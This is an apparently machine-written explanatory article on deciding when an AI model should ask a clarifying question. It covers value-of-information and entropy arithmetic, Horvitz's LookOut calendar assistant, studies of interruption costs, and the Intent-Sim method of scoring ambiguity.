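# Deciding when a clarifying question pays off: estimating uncertainty about what a user wants

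## What has to be estimated before asking

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks to find out what its user wants. Requests nearly always leave something out. Someone who asks a colleague to book "the usual room" trusts the colleague to know which room, on which day and for how long, and a colleague who doesn't know can guess or ask. Software assistants face the same choice, and face it more often now that large language models (programs trained on text that take instructions in ordinary language) book travel and buy goods based on a single sentence. A wrong guess can lead to the wrong ticket, but a question takes a moment of the user's attention, and an assistant that asks about everything saves little work.

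Statisticians and decision analysts worked out most of the arithmetic for deciding whether to ask before acting in the 1950s and 1960s, for use in factory inspections and laboratory experiments. Researchers on language-model assistants now use it almost unchanged. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deciding when such an assistant should interrupt the user, lists three factors: how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong act would do, and how much effort the question demands of the user. An assistant that estimates only the ambiguity will ask at the wrong times.

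### Acting now and acting after an answer

A user writes, "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday." One Portland is in Oregon and another is in Maine. The user's *intent*, written θ, is what they actually want, and the request describes it only in part. The assistant cannot see the intent, but it can hold a *belief*, written b, which gives each possible intent a probability. Suppose the user's past trips put Oregon at 0.7 and Maine at 0.3, and that the right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

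Every act a then has an expected utility, which is the average of its worth U under each intent, weighted by the belief:

EU(a) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a), summed over the intents θ

Booking Oregon comes to 0.7 and booking Maine to 0.3. An assistant that acts at once takes the better of the two, so the value of acting now is

V(b) = max EU(a), over the available acts a

which is 0.7 here. Suppose instead that the assistant asks "Oregon or Maine?" and that users always answer correctly. It will then make the right booking whichever answer comes back, and the value rises to 1. In less tidy cases the assistant has to average over the answers it might get, each of which would leave it with a different belief. The *value of information* (VoI) of a question q is the improvement that this average brings:

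VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y

For the two Portlands it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Against it stands the *question cost*, the user's time and lost attention, measured on the same scale as the booking. If a question costs 0.1, asking leaves a net gain of 0.2 and the assistant should ask. Dong and colleagues state the rule in this form: subtract the cost from the VoI of each candidate question, ask the one with the highest result, and act as soon as no result is above zero. (Usage varies a little. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the name VoI to the value after the answer, before subtracting the value of acting now.)

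Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer built the general version of this calculation in 1961. According to Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, their worked case was a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured items and can first inspect a sample for defects. Inspecting plays the part of asking, and accepting or rejecting is the act that ends the matter and has a price. The limiting case, in which the answer removes all doubt about the matter asked, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, follow Ronald Howard's work of 1966 in defining it as the most a decision maker would pay to learn an uncertain quantity before acting. In the notation above it is

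EVPI = Σ b(θ) · max U(θ, a) − V(b)

where the maximum now comes inside the sum, because the assistant picks the best act separately for each intent. A reliable answer about Portland settles everything that matters, so its VoI equals the EVPI. Most questions settle less. Poh and Horvitz proved that if one quantity affects the outcome only by way of another, learning the first can never be worth more than learning the second. A user's answer affects the outcome only through what it reveals about the intent, so the EVPI of the intent puts a ceiling on every question the assistant could think up. This makes a cheap screen: when the ceiling is below the question cost, there is no point in drafting questions at all.

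Manathunga and colleagues point out that subtracting the cost of information from its value requires expressing both in the same units, and that epidemiologists often avoid the method because they cannot do this. Health economists use an explicit exchange rate. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, writes the net benefit of a treatment as λQ − C, where Q is the health effect, C is the cost, and λ is the amount that one unit of health is worth. For an assistant, somebody has to decide how many seconds of a user's attention are equivalent to booking one wrong flight, and statistical methods cannot make that decision. Poh and Horvitz also note that the price someone would pay for information generally equals the difference in expected utility only if that person is neutral towards risk. Most work on assistants assumes risk neutrality without comment.

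### Bits are a different currency

Uncertainty itself has an older measure. Claude Shannon's *entropy*,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ)

gives the spread of a belief in bits. It is zero when one intent is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely intents and 2 bits for four. The belief of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how far it can be expected to lower this number, a quantity now called *expected information gain* (EIG):

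EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) · H(b after y)

A reliable answer about Portland removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The formula for expected information gain (EIG) doesn't include flights, money or what happens after a wrong booking. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley did not derive the criterion from decision theory, and José Bernardo first justified it that way in 1979. Bernardo's argument, as Manathunga and colleagues summarise it, concerns someone whose task is to report a probability distribution and whose reward depends on the report. Under mild conditions the reward must be logarithmic, and EIG is then exactly the expected improvement in reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reach the same result from their own calculation of the gain from asking. When they replace the task reward with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives the true intent, and set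 the costs to zero, that gain becomes the EIG. So EIG is the value of information for an agent whose job ends with stating a belief, whereas a travel assistant has to book something.

Five versions of the booking show how far the two measures can part. The question costs 0.1 in all of them.

| Case | Entropy (bits) | Value of acting now | Value after an answer | VoI | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
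| Oregon 0.7, Maine 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | ask |
| Oregon 0.95, Maine 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | act |
| Oregon 0.95, Maine 0.05, and a wrong booking costs 10 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | ask |
| Oregon 0.7, Maine 0.3, and answers are correct 90% of the time | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | ask |
| Four equally likely intents, and one booking suits them all | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | act |

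When the assistant is 95% sure and a wrong booking earns nothing, asking a question isn't worthwhile. If the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong booking has a value of −10, the value of acting now falls to 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The VoI rises to 0.55, nearly twice what it was for the far more ambiguous request in the first row. The assistant's belief and its entropy are the same in the second and third rows, but the better choice changes from acting to asking. A *threshold rule*, which asks whenever an uncertainty score passes a fixed level, must treat those two rows alike at any level. A designer can reset the level for each task, but that amounts to accounting for the stakes by hand.

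In the last row, the user might care most about the price, the arrival time, a direct route or the airline, and the assistant has no idea which. Asking would yield 2 bits, the largest gain in the table, so an assistant that chooses questions by information gain will ask this one first. But if only one flight leaves on Friday, the assistant will book it whatever the user replies. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) formally states the general principle that information has value only if it can change what the agent does.

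The fourth row covers users who misread the question or click the wrong button. If 10% of answers are wrong, the user will say "Oregon" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "Maine" with probability 0.34. The assistant books according to the answer and is right 90% of the time, so the VoI drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and the EIG from 0.88 bits to 0.46. Asking is still worthwhile, but the net benefit is halved. Later experiments with the game Battleship made such unreliable answers central to choosing questions.

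### Why a free answer cannot hurt, and when it does

Before counting the drawbacks of asking, the value of information (VoI) is never negative for an agent whose beliefs are correct. Informally, this is because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

The proof is short and shows what the result depends on. For any fixed act, expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability of Oregon. Booking Oregon gives a line that climbs from 0 to 1, and booking Maine gives one that falls from 1 to 0. V(b) follows whichever line is higher, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. A maximum of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it bends upwards. An answer moves the belief to a new point on the horizontal axis. The agent can't know beforehand which point, but if it updates by Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs average out to the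 old one. With 90% reliable answers, "Oregon" moves the probability from 0.7 up to 0.955 and "Maine" moves it down to 0.206. Weighting these by the answers' probabilities, 0.66 and 0.34, gives 0.7 again. On a convex curve, the average height at the new points cannot be lower than the height at their average (Jensen's inequality). Here the heights average 0.9, against 0.7 for acting now.

Poh and Horvitz prove the case of perfect information using a table of payoffs, with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. Each payoff is weighted by the probability of its state. The sum of the best entries in each column is always at least as large as the largest row total.

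The picture also shows when an answer has no value. If every possible new belief stays on the same arm of the V, the same act remains best and the average does not rise. Take the assistant that is 95% sure of Oregon, and suppose answers are 90% reliable. Even after hearing "Maine", it should still put Oregon at 0.68 and book Oregon. The question has a positive EIG, about 0.12 bits, but zero VoI. The surprising answer also *raises* the entropy, from 0.29 bits to 0.91. *Optimal experimental design* makes the general point that new data lower entropy on average but need not do so in every instance. An assistant that is less sure after an unexpected answer may still have updated correctly.

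Asking can do harm when the assistant has wrong beliefs about the user. In the same example, suppose it assumes that users never make mistakes when in fact one answer in ten is wrong. It computes a VoI of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, asks, and books whatever it hears. It is then right 90% of the time, whereas booking without asking would have been right 95% of the time, so the question lowers the expected value by 0.05 even before counting the user's effort. With the non-refundable ticket, the assistant expects to gain 0.55 but loses 0.55, since following the answers is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 and booking Oregon straight away was worth 0.45. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes the general form of this failure, in which an agent that overreacts to information abandons its original choice too eagerly and can do worse than if it had learned nothing, even with only two acts to choose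 from. The paper also cites work showing that under a broad range of other non-Bayesian updating rules, some information is never worse than none.

A wrong starting belief can instead do harm by keeping the assistant from asking. If users always answer truthfully and completely, an answer cannot mislead the assistant, however bad its first guess was. But an assistant that gives Oregon a probability of 0.95 when 0.7 would be right calculates a VoI of 0.05. That is below the 0.1 needed to justify the question, so it doesn't ask and misses an answer worth 0.3. This is a failure of *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out to be true, which the whole method depends on.

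The conditions of the proof are a particular concern for language-model assistants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, draws imagined answers from its own predicted distribution, and chooses among the same acts before and after the answer. Dong and colleagues obtain the updated belief by showing the model an imagined question and answer and prompting it to state its probabilities again. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the new beliefs average out to the old one. If they don't, the computed VoI can be too high, too low, or even negative for reasons unrelated to the question.

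The condition on acts is also hard to meet, because a model usually proposes a few candidate acts instead of searching all of them, and proposes different ones after hearing the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. Suppose payoffs span a range D, the model draws K candidates after the answer, and each draw has at most a probability δ of falling more than ε short of the best act. Asking still beats acting now whenever the gain under ideal choice exceeds ε + (D − ε)δᴷ. With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.08 for five candidates and 0.525 for one. The gain in the first row of the table is well above the first threshold but doesn't reach the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so asking may still be better when the gain is below the threshold, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

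### What the user cannot tell the assistant

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows exactly what to do once it knows the intent, but often it doesn't. A language model that is uncertain between two answers may be unsure what the user means or unsure of the facts, and the user can supply the missing information only in the first case. For example, someone who asks which singer appears on a record can say which version of the record they mean, but they don't know the singer's name. Researchers often call uncertainty about the input *aleatoric* and uncertainty about the facts *epistemic*.

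Entropy over a model's answers mixes the two. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) discusses a formula that separates them. For a request x, an answer Y and possible clarifications C, the part that clarifying would remove is

H(Y given x) − Σ p(c) · H(Y given x and c), summed over the clarifications c

If a question has two equally likely readings and the model knows the answer to each, its answers carry 1 bit of entropy. Clarification removes the whole bit, so the formula gives 1. If a question has only one reading but the model is evenly split between two names, its answers also carry 1 bit, but no clarification can remove it, so the formula gives 0. A rule based only on how much sampled answers disagree would ask in both cases.

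Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured how much clarification can help when a model lacks knowledge. They used 1,832 real search questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators listed each question's possible readings and their answers. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could refer to the recording, on which Merry Clayton sang, or to the tour, on which Lisa Fischer did. The researchers picked one reading as the user's intent and compared a model's accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on a version that spelled out that reading, which simulates a perfect clarifying question with a perfect reply. Spelling out the reading raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, but raised that of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only from 33.1% to 33.7%.

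Those differences are effectively VoI, measured in correct answers. For Gemini, the average is 0.096 per question, just under the 0.1 penalty for asking in the booking example, so asking every time would not be worthwhile with that penalty. But only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, and all of the improvement must come from these, so the gain per ambiguous question is about 0.16. An assistant that could identify the ambiguous questions should therefore ask about them. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is about 0.01 even on ambiguous questions, so hardly any clarifying question would be worth a user's time.

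Let q be the probability that the assistant gets the task right once it knows the intent. For the first Portland request, the value of acting now is then 0.7q and the value after an answer is q, so the VoI falls from 0.3 to 0.3q. If asking lowers the value by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when q is above one third. Not knowing the facts therefore makes a question less valuable, but it also makes the model's answers vary more, which makes a threshold rule more likely to trigger a question. In that case, it helps more to look up the facts or admit not knowing them.

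The same request can therefore warrant a clarifying question from one model and not from another. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as dependent on the responding model's knowledge, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to this. One earlier method it describes has the model rewrite the question to be more specific, then measures how far the model's uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports a similar test. Clarification reduced a model's uncertainty most on questions that the paper's method had labelled ambiguous, less where ambiguity and missing knowledge occurred together, and least where only knowledge was missing. Uncertainty still fell modestly in the last group, perhaps because a fuller question helps the model recall what it does know, so the two kinds of uncertainty are somewhat hard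 to separate in practice.

Models are poor at making that distinction themselves. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) divides a model's uncertainty into ambiguity, missing documents and lack of ability, and reports that weaker models tend to attribute their uncertainty to ambiguity and ask the user. Baan and colleagues saw something similar when they showed models ten of their own sampled answers and let them choose whether to answer, ask or abstain. Across the six models and the prompts they tried, between 53.5% and 76.7% of the original questions that led a model to ask for clarification were ambiguous, compared with 58.5% of the whole collection, so some models did little better than asking at random. Some clarifying questions were about ambiguities that didn't exist. When the sampled answers named several actors for one role, a model would assume that there were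 several adaptations of the film and ask the user which one was meant.

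## LookOut, a calendar assistant that computed when to interrupt

In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Outlook. Its one job was to find the meeting proposed in an email and draft the appointment. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut compared the expected utilities of its possible actions, which included asking the user a question. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses LookOut to argue for interfaces in which either the user or the software can take the next step, which requires the software to judge when its help is welcome.

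### From an email to a probability

LookOut passed the header, subject and body of each opened message to a text classifier, which returned p, the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how strongly each feature of a text counts for or against a category. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut distinguished only two intents, wanting calendar help or not wanting it, so p fully described its uncertainty about what the user wanted.

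If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, counting relative dates from the day the message was written, so that "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't determine a time, it showed the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user instead of asking, because Horvitz preferred a correct but less precise result to a precise guess that the user would have to undo. LookOut's questions were about whether the user wanted help at all. In one mode, an animated character asked this aloud and recognized replies such as "sure" and "go away".

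Every later step depends on the calibration of p, and the training set gives some reason to doubt it. Half of the training messages were relevant, but the share in a real inbox may be far lower. If it is one in ten, a score of 0.8 from a classifier trained on an even mix should be corrected to about 0.31, because adjusting for the true share divides the odds of 4 to 1 by nine. Horvitz mentions no such correction and gives no accuracy figure. LookOut did keep learning, however, by storing a message as a new relevant example if the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. The training set could therefore become more like the user's own mail.

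### Two thresholds from three lines

The choice between doing nothing, asking and acting depends on six utilities. Horvitz does not list LookOut's default values, so this table uses invented ones.

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Weighting each row by the probabilities p and 1 − p gives three expected utilities:

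EU(act) = p

EU(ask) = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

EU(nothing) = 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

As p rises, the expected utility of doing nothing falls, that of acting climbs, and that of asking barely changes. Doing nothing and asking have equal expected utility when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Asking and acting are equal when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With these utilities, LookOut would do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.56. Asking helps most at that point, where its expected utility is 0.76, compared with 0.56 for either alternative.

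The line for asking already includes the burden of the question. A truthful answer lets LookOut do the right thing, which is worth 1 whatever the user wants. The values of 0.8 and 0.7 for asking therefore imply that the question reduces the value by 0.2 for a user who wanted help and by 0.3 for one who didn't.

Entropy alone could not guide these decisions, because it is the same at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, but LookOut should do nothing at 0.2 and act at 0.8.

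Horvitz let the utilities vary with the situation, so the thresholds vary too. In the next table, the invented values change a little at a time.

| Change in the utilities | Ask from | Act from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| An unwanted act is a grave error (−2 instead of 0) | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| The user is rushed, so missed help is worse (0 instead of 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| The user is concentrating, so an unwanted question is worse (0.4 instead of 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
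| As in the row above, and an unwanted act is worse too (−1 instead of 0) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Questions are very disruptive (0.6 if the user wants help, 0.4 if not) | never | 0.56 |

A more serious error widens the range in which asking is best, but only by raising its upper end. The effect of the user's concentration depends on what it makes more annoying. If it affects only the question, the threshold for acting falls, and LookOut would more often open an appointment without asking first. That makes little sense for someone deep in other work, who would also be annoyed by an unexpected window. In Horvitz's own example, deeper focus makes an unwanted action worse, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold, because an unwanted appointment then covers less of what the user is doing.

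Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz points out that a threshold still implies utilities. Setting the threshold for acting at 0.9, for example, implies that, compared with asking first, an unwanted appointment does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. Dong and colleagues consider such thresholds brittle because they need retuning, a problem LookOut largely avoided because it had only one task.

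### When to make the offer

An offer of help can come too early even when the user wants it. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, slowly for short messages, then steeply, then levelling off. LookOut used a default delay based on these studies, but could also fit a curve to one user's habits or wait for a fixed time. After asking a question, it waited for an answer for a period that depended on p, and waited longer if the user said "hmmm". If no answer came, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

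These delays time the offer to suit the user's attention. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that in longer jobs the value of the answer also changes, because an agent may already have built on a wrong assumption by the time it asks.

### Measuring the cost of an interruption

The weakest numbers in the calculation are the costs of bothering someone. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), expressed them in money. They asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given interruption, such as a phone call or an on-screen alert, in a given state of attention, and then averaged over the states:

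expected cost = Σ p(state) · cost(interruption, state)

As an invented example, suppose a user would pay $8 to avoid a call while concentrating and $1 otherwise. If the system estimates a 25% chance that the user is concentrating, the expected cost of calling is $2.75.

To estimate the user's state, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people working in their offices while software logged their computer use, calendar entries, nearby sounds and where they looked. The subjects then watched the recordings and rated how disruptive an interruption would have been during each stretch, as low, medium or high. For two subjects with five hours of recordings each, the models identified the level correctly in 73% and 64% of the test segments. Always choosing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. The test probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the researchers picked the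 test segments at random. The first subject's 9,384 two-second segments contained only 202 changes of level, so most test segments had near-identical neighbours in the training data.

The models also transferred badly. The first subject's model was right 28% of the time on the second subject, and the second's was right 32% of the time on the first, both worse than always choosing the most common level. Training on the pooled recordings of three people, including these two, brought accuracy to 55% and 66%. A new user would therefore have to supply training data, and collecting it can mean more interruptions. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* (2004) interrupted people during a training phase to ask how interruptible they were.

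Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 other people edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web, while a full-screen window sometimes appeared and made them choose a headline for a news story. It appeared at a predicted good moment (just after a correction, for example), at a predicted bad one (in the middle of typing), at random, or not at all. Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. People also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when the window appeared at good moments. Between good moments and random timing, only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant. Timing had no significant effect on how long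 the tasks took or how quickly people went back to them.

A recent trial with programmers also supports interrupting between steps. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), an AI assistant offered unprompted help 398 times. The programmers took up 53% of the offers, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They took up 73% of offers made after a change of several lines, the highest rate. Offering help whenever a programmer finished a block of code produced too many offers, although that also looks like a natural break.

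Working speed is a poor measure of the harm interruptions do, because interrupted people can work faster while feeling more stressed. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them students, played a personnel manager answering three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes by telephone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, people took 22.8 minutes for the undisturbed batch and 20.3 and 20.6 minutes for the other two. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote slightly shorter emails. Their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their ratings of frustration and effort also rose. The researchers suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

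Mark and colleagues also varied the subject of the interruptions. In one batch the supervisor asked about personnel matters, which were related to the task, and in the other about unrelated things like the number of hot dogs for a party. The related questions were no less disruptive in time or stress. This is evidence against assuming that a clarifying question causes little disruption because it concerns the task in hand. However, the supervisor's questions did not help anyone answer an email, whereas a good clarifying question would.

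Field data suggest much longer delays. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at Microsoft. After turning to an email alert, people took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and around 16 more to resume the work itself. For instant messages, the two periods were about 8 and 11 to 12 minutes. But people used the break to read other mail and do other jobs, so the alert did not cause all of the delay. The same caution applies to the 23 minutes and 15 seconds that Gloria Mark cited in a Gallup interview. That is the average time before office workers resumed interrupted work on the same day, usually after about two other tasks, not the time they needed to regain their concentration.

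The measured effect of an interruption ranges from a net saving of time to a loss of nearly half an hour, depending on the work and on when the researchers stopped timing. None of these experiments measured how much time a user loses to one short question from an assistant while waiting for its result.

### One goal and six numbers

LookOut could use rough utilities because the rest of its problem was small. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes systems of this kind as deciding about one candidate service within a bounded interaction. The designer had named the goal in advance, so the question was always nearly the same, and six utilities covered every outcome. An assistant choosing among four acts under four readings of a request would need 16 utilities, plus those for asking different questions.

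Recent proposals keep Horvitz's comparison but add more terms. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lets a language-model agent stay silent, ask, offer a draft or act, with separate costs for interrupting, asking, wrong execution and loss of privacy. It also holds that expected benefit, however large, cannot replace authorisation, a limit that LookOut's utilities did not express. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a language model scores how demanding and how justified each question is, but someone must still choose the weight that converts this score into lost reward. A simple threshold can still be enough when the problem is narrow. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves that, for a single blocked task, an optimal policy is to search until a fixed number of attempts have failed and then ask a person.

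The missing list of goals is harder to replace than the utilities. Someone who tells an assistant to "get something ready for Thursday's meeting" may want slides, an agenda, a room or last month's figures, and no designer has trained a classifier for each. The assistant has to list the possible goals itself before it can assign them probabilities.

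## Intent-Sim and ClarifyGPT: measuring disagreement among sampled readings

A language model can propose the possible goals that LookOut's designer had to name, because it can continue the same text in many different ways. Repeated samples from the model should mostly agree if a request has one natural reading and differ if it has several. In October and November 2023, three research groups released methods that score this disagreement. One had the model simulate the user's replies to a question, one had it write programs, and one had it answer clarified versions of the request. The models they tested and the accuracy figures they reported are long out of date, but researchers still build on the methods.

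### Intent-Sim: ten imagined replies

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, had the model play both sides of the conversation. Their method, Intent-Sim, has four steps.

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question, choosing the most probable word each time.
2. The same model plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness so that the replies can differ.
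3. An entailment model, a smaller program that judges whether one sentence follows from another, compares every pair of replies. If either reply follows from the other, the two go into the same group.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of one intent, and the entropy of these shares is the score.

In one of the paper's examples, the request is to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, and the model's question is what type of trunk the user means. Of the imagined replies, 60% describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest. With ten replies, that is a split of 6 to 4:

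H = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

In another example, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether they mean awards or nominations. The answer is awards in 80% of the replies. This split has an entropy of 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits, so an assistant that could ask only one of these questions would ask about the trunk.

A single vague reply can make the grouping step merge two intents, because two replies are linked if either one follows from the other, and all linked replies join the same group. For example, "a large storage space" might follow from both "the storage compartment of a car" and "a wooden storage chest". One such reply among the ten could put them all into one group, and the score would drop from 0.97 to zero.

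The shares are also not quite the model's own probabilities, because Zhang and Choi sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely. This setting squares the probability of each candidate word and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single word determines the reply, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.62.

Ten replies also give only a coarse score. If they fall into at most two groups, only six scores are possible: 0, 0.47, 0.72, 0.88, 0.97 and 1 bit. Chance can easily move a request from one score to the next. Suppose the true sampling probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Ten replies will then split 6 to 4 in favor of the more likely group about 20% of the time and 8 to 2 about 23% of the time, so the trunk and Grammys examples could get different scores even if they were equally ambiguous.

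### Spending a fixed number of questions

Zhang and Choi gave the assistant a budget for clarifying questions rather than a fixed score above which it should ask, because people in a hurry want fewer questions and high stakes justify more. Each method scores every input in a test set, and the assistant clarifies the b% with the highest scores and answers the rest directly. Zhang and Choi then compare the improvement with the gain from clarifying every input. Clarifying a random b% of inputs achieves b% of that gain on average, so a useful score has to achieve more.

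Setting a budget for questions is similar to weighing each question's value against the burden of asking it. If the scores were the true value of information and every question were equally burdensome, asking in order from the highest score until the budget ran out would be equivalent to asking whenever the value exceeded a threshold set by the size of the budget.

The test covered 1,482 questions from AmbigQA, 504 ambiguous sentence pairs and 352 translations from English to French. For each sentence pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. GPT-3 and two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 did the tasks, but only GPT-3 did the translation part of the budget test. Clarification had made the Llama models worse at picking the right translation.

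The table also gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of two methods. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input on which clarification improves the model's output scores higher than a randomly chosen input on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison method scores each input by the entropy over the model's own answers to the original request.

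| Task and model | AUROC of Intent-Sim | AUROC of entropy over answers | Share of possible gain captured by Intent-Sim, asking on 10%, 20% and 30% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 0.467 | 24%, 24%, 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 0.525 | 14%, 23%, 32% |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 17%, 29%, 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 | 6%, 19%, 26% |
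| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 | 11%, 17%, 37% |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.531 | 13%, 21%, 24% |

When questions were limited to 10% of the inputs, the smallest share tested, the best result came from the smaller Llama model on the inference task. It captured 24% of the possible gain. Accuracy rose from about 41% to 44.3%, or roughly one more correct answer for every three questions. But asking on the next 10% added nothing, and asking on the 10% after that lowered accuracy by more than a point. Some clarifications evidently made this model's answers worse, which can't be predicted from a score that measures only ambiguity.

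GPT-3 had less to gain from clarification on question answering. The reported percentages imply that clarifying every input would have added about 4.7 points. When only 10% of inputs could be clarified, each clarifying question added about 0.08 correct answers if Intent-Sim chose the inputs, compared with 0.047 if they were chosen at random. Both gains are below the 0.1 that the booking example subtracts for each question, so by that standard neither method's questions would be worth asking on average.

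Intent-Sim's AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, so it was at best a modest guide to which inputs would benefit from clarification. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and Choi state that both entropy methods beat random selection under all budgets, but in their results Intent-Sim did so in only 12 of 18 cases and entropy over answers in nine. On question answering with GPT-3, the two methods gave identical accuracies at every budget and nearly identical AUROCs. In the published version, Zhang and Choi (2025) mark Intent-Sim's 0.003 lead in AUROC there as statistically significant, but a lead that small would make no difference to a user.

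The gains also depend on unusually good questions. Zhang and Choi wanted to test *when* to ask separately from what to ask, so they had GPT-3.5 write each clarifying exchange with the annotators' readings in its prompt. Intent-Sim generates separate questions to compute its score. A deployed assistant would have to write its question without the list of readings, and a poor question would produce a smaller gain.

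The measured benefit of clarification also depends on how the test weights different intents. On the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8% when the intents came from annotators' original answers, which favour common readings. When every listed reading counted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. A model that guesses the usual meaning is often right, so the average gain from asking looks smaller than the gain for people who mean something else.

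### Doubt about the user or about the facts

Entropy over answers, often called semantic entropy, was already a common way to detect errors. The model answers the request several times, and the method groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. This entropy combines uncertainty about what the request means with uncertainty about the facts. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an error predictor trained on semantic entropy gave an ambiguous question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer because the sampled answers varied. On ambiguous datasets, a simpler score based on the model's output probabilities often did better than semantic entropy.

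Intent-Sim avoids this confusion by considering only what the user might mean, but it doesn't measure whether the meaning changes the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates both parts of the uncertainty. In its method, a model writes several clarified versions of a request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might add "This country refers to the US", and others might name other countries. A model then answers each version ten times.

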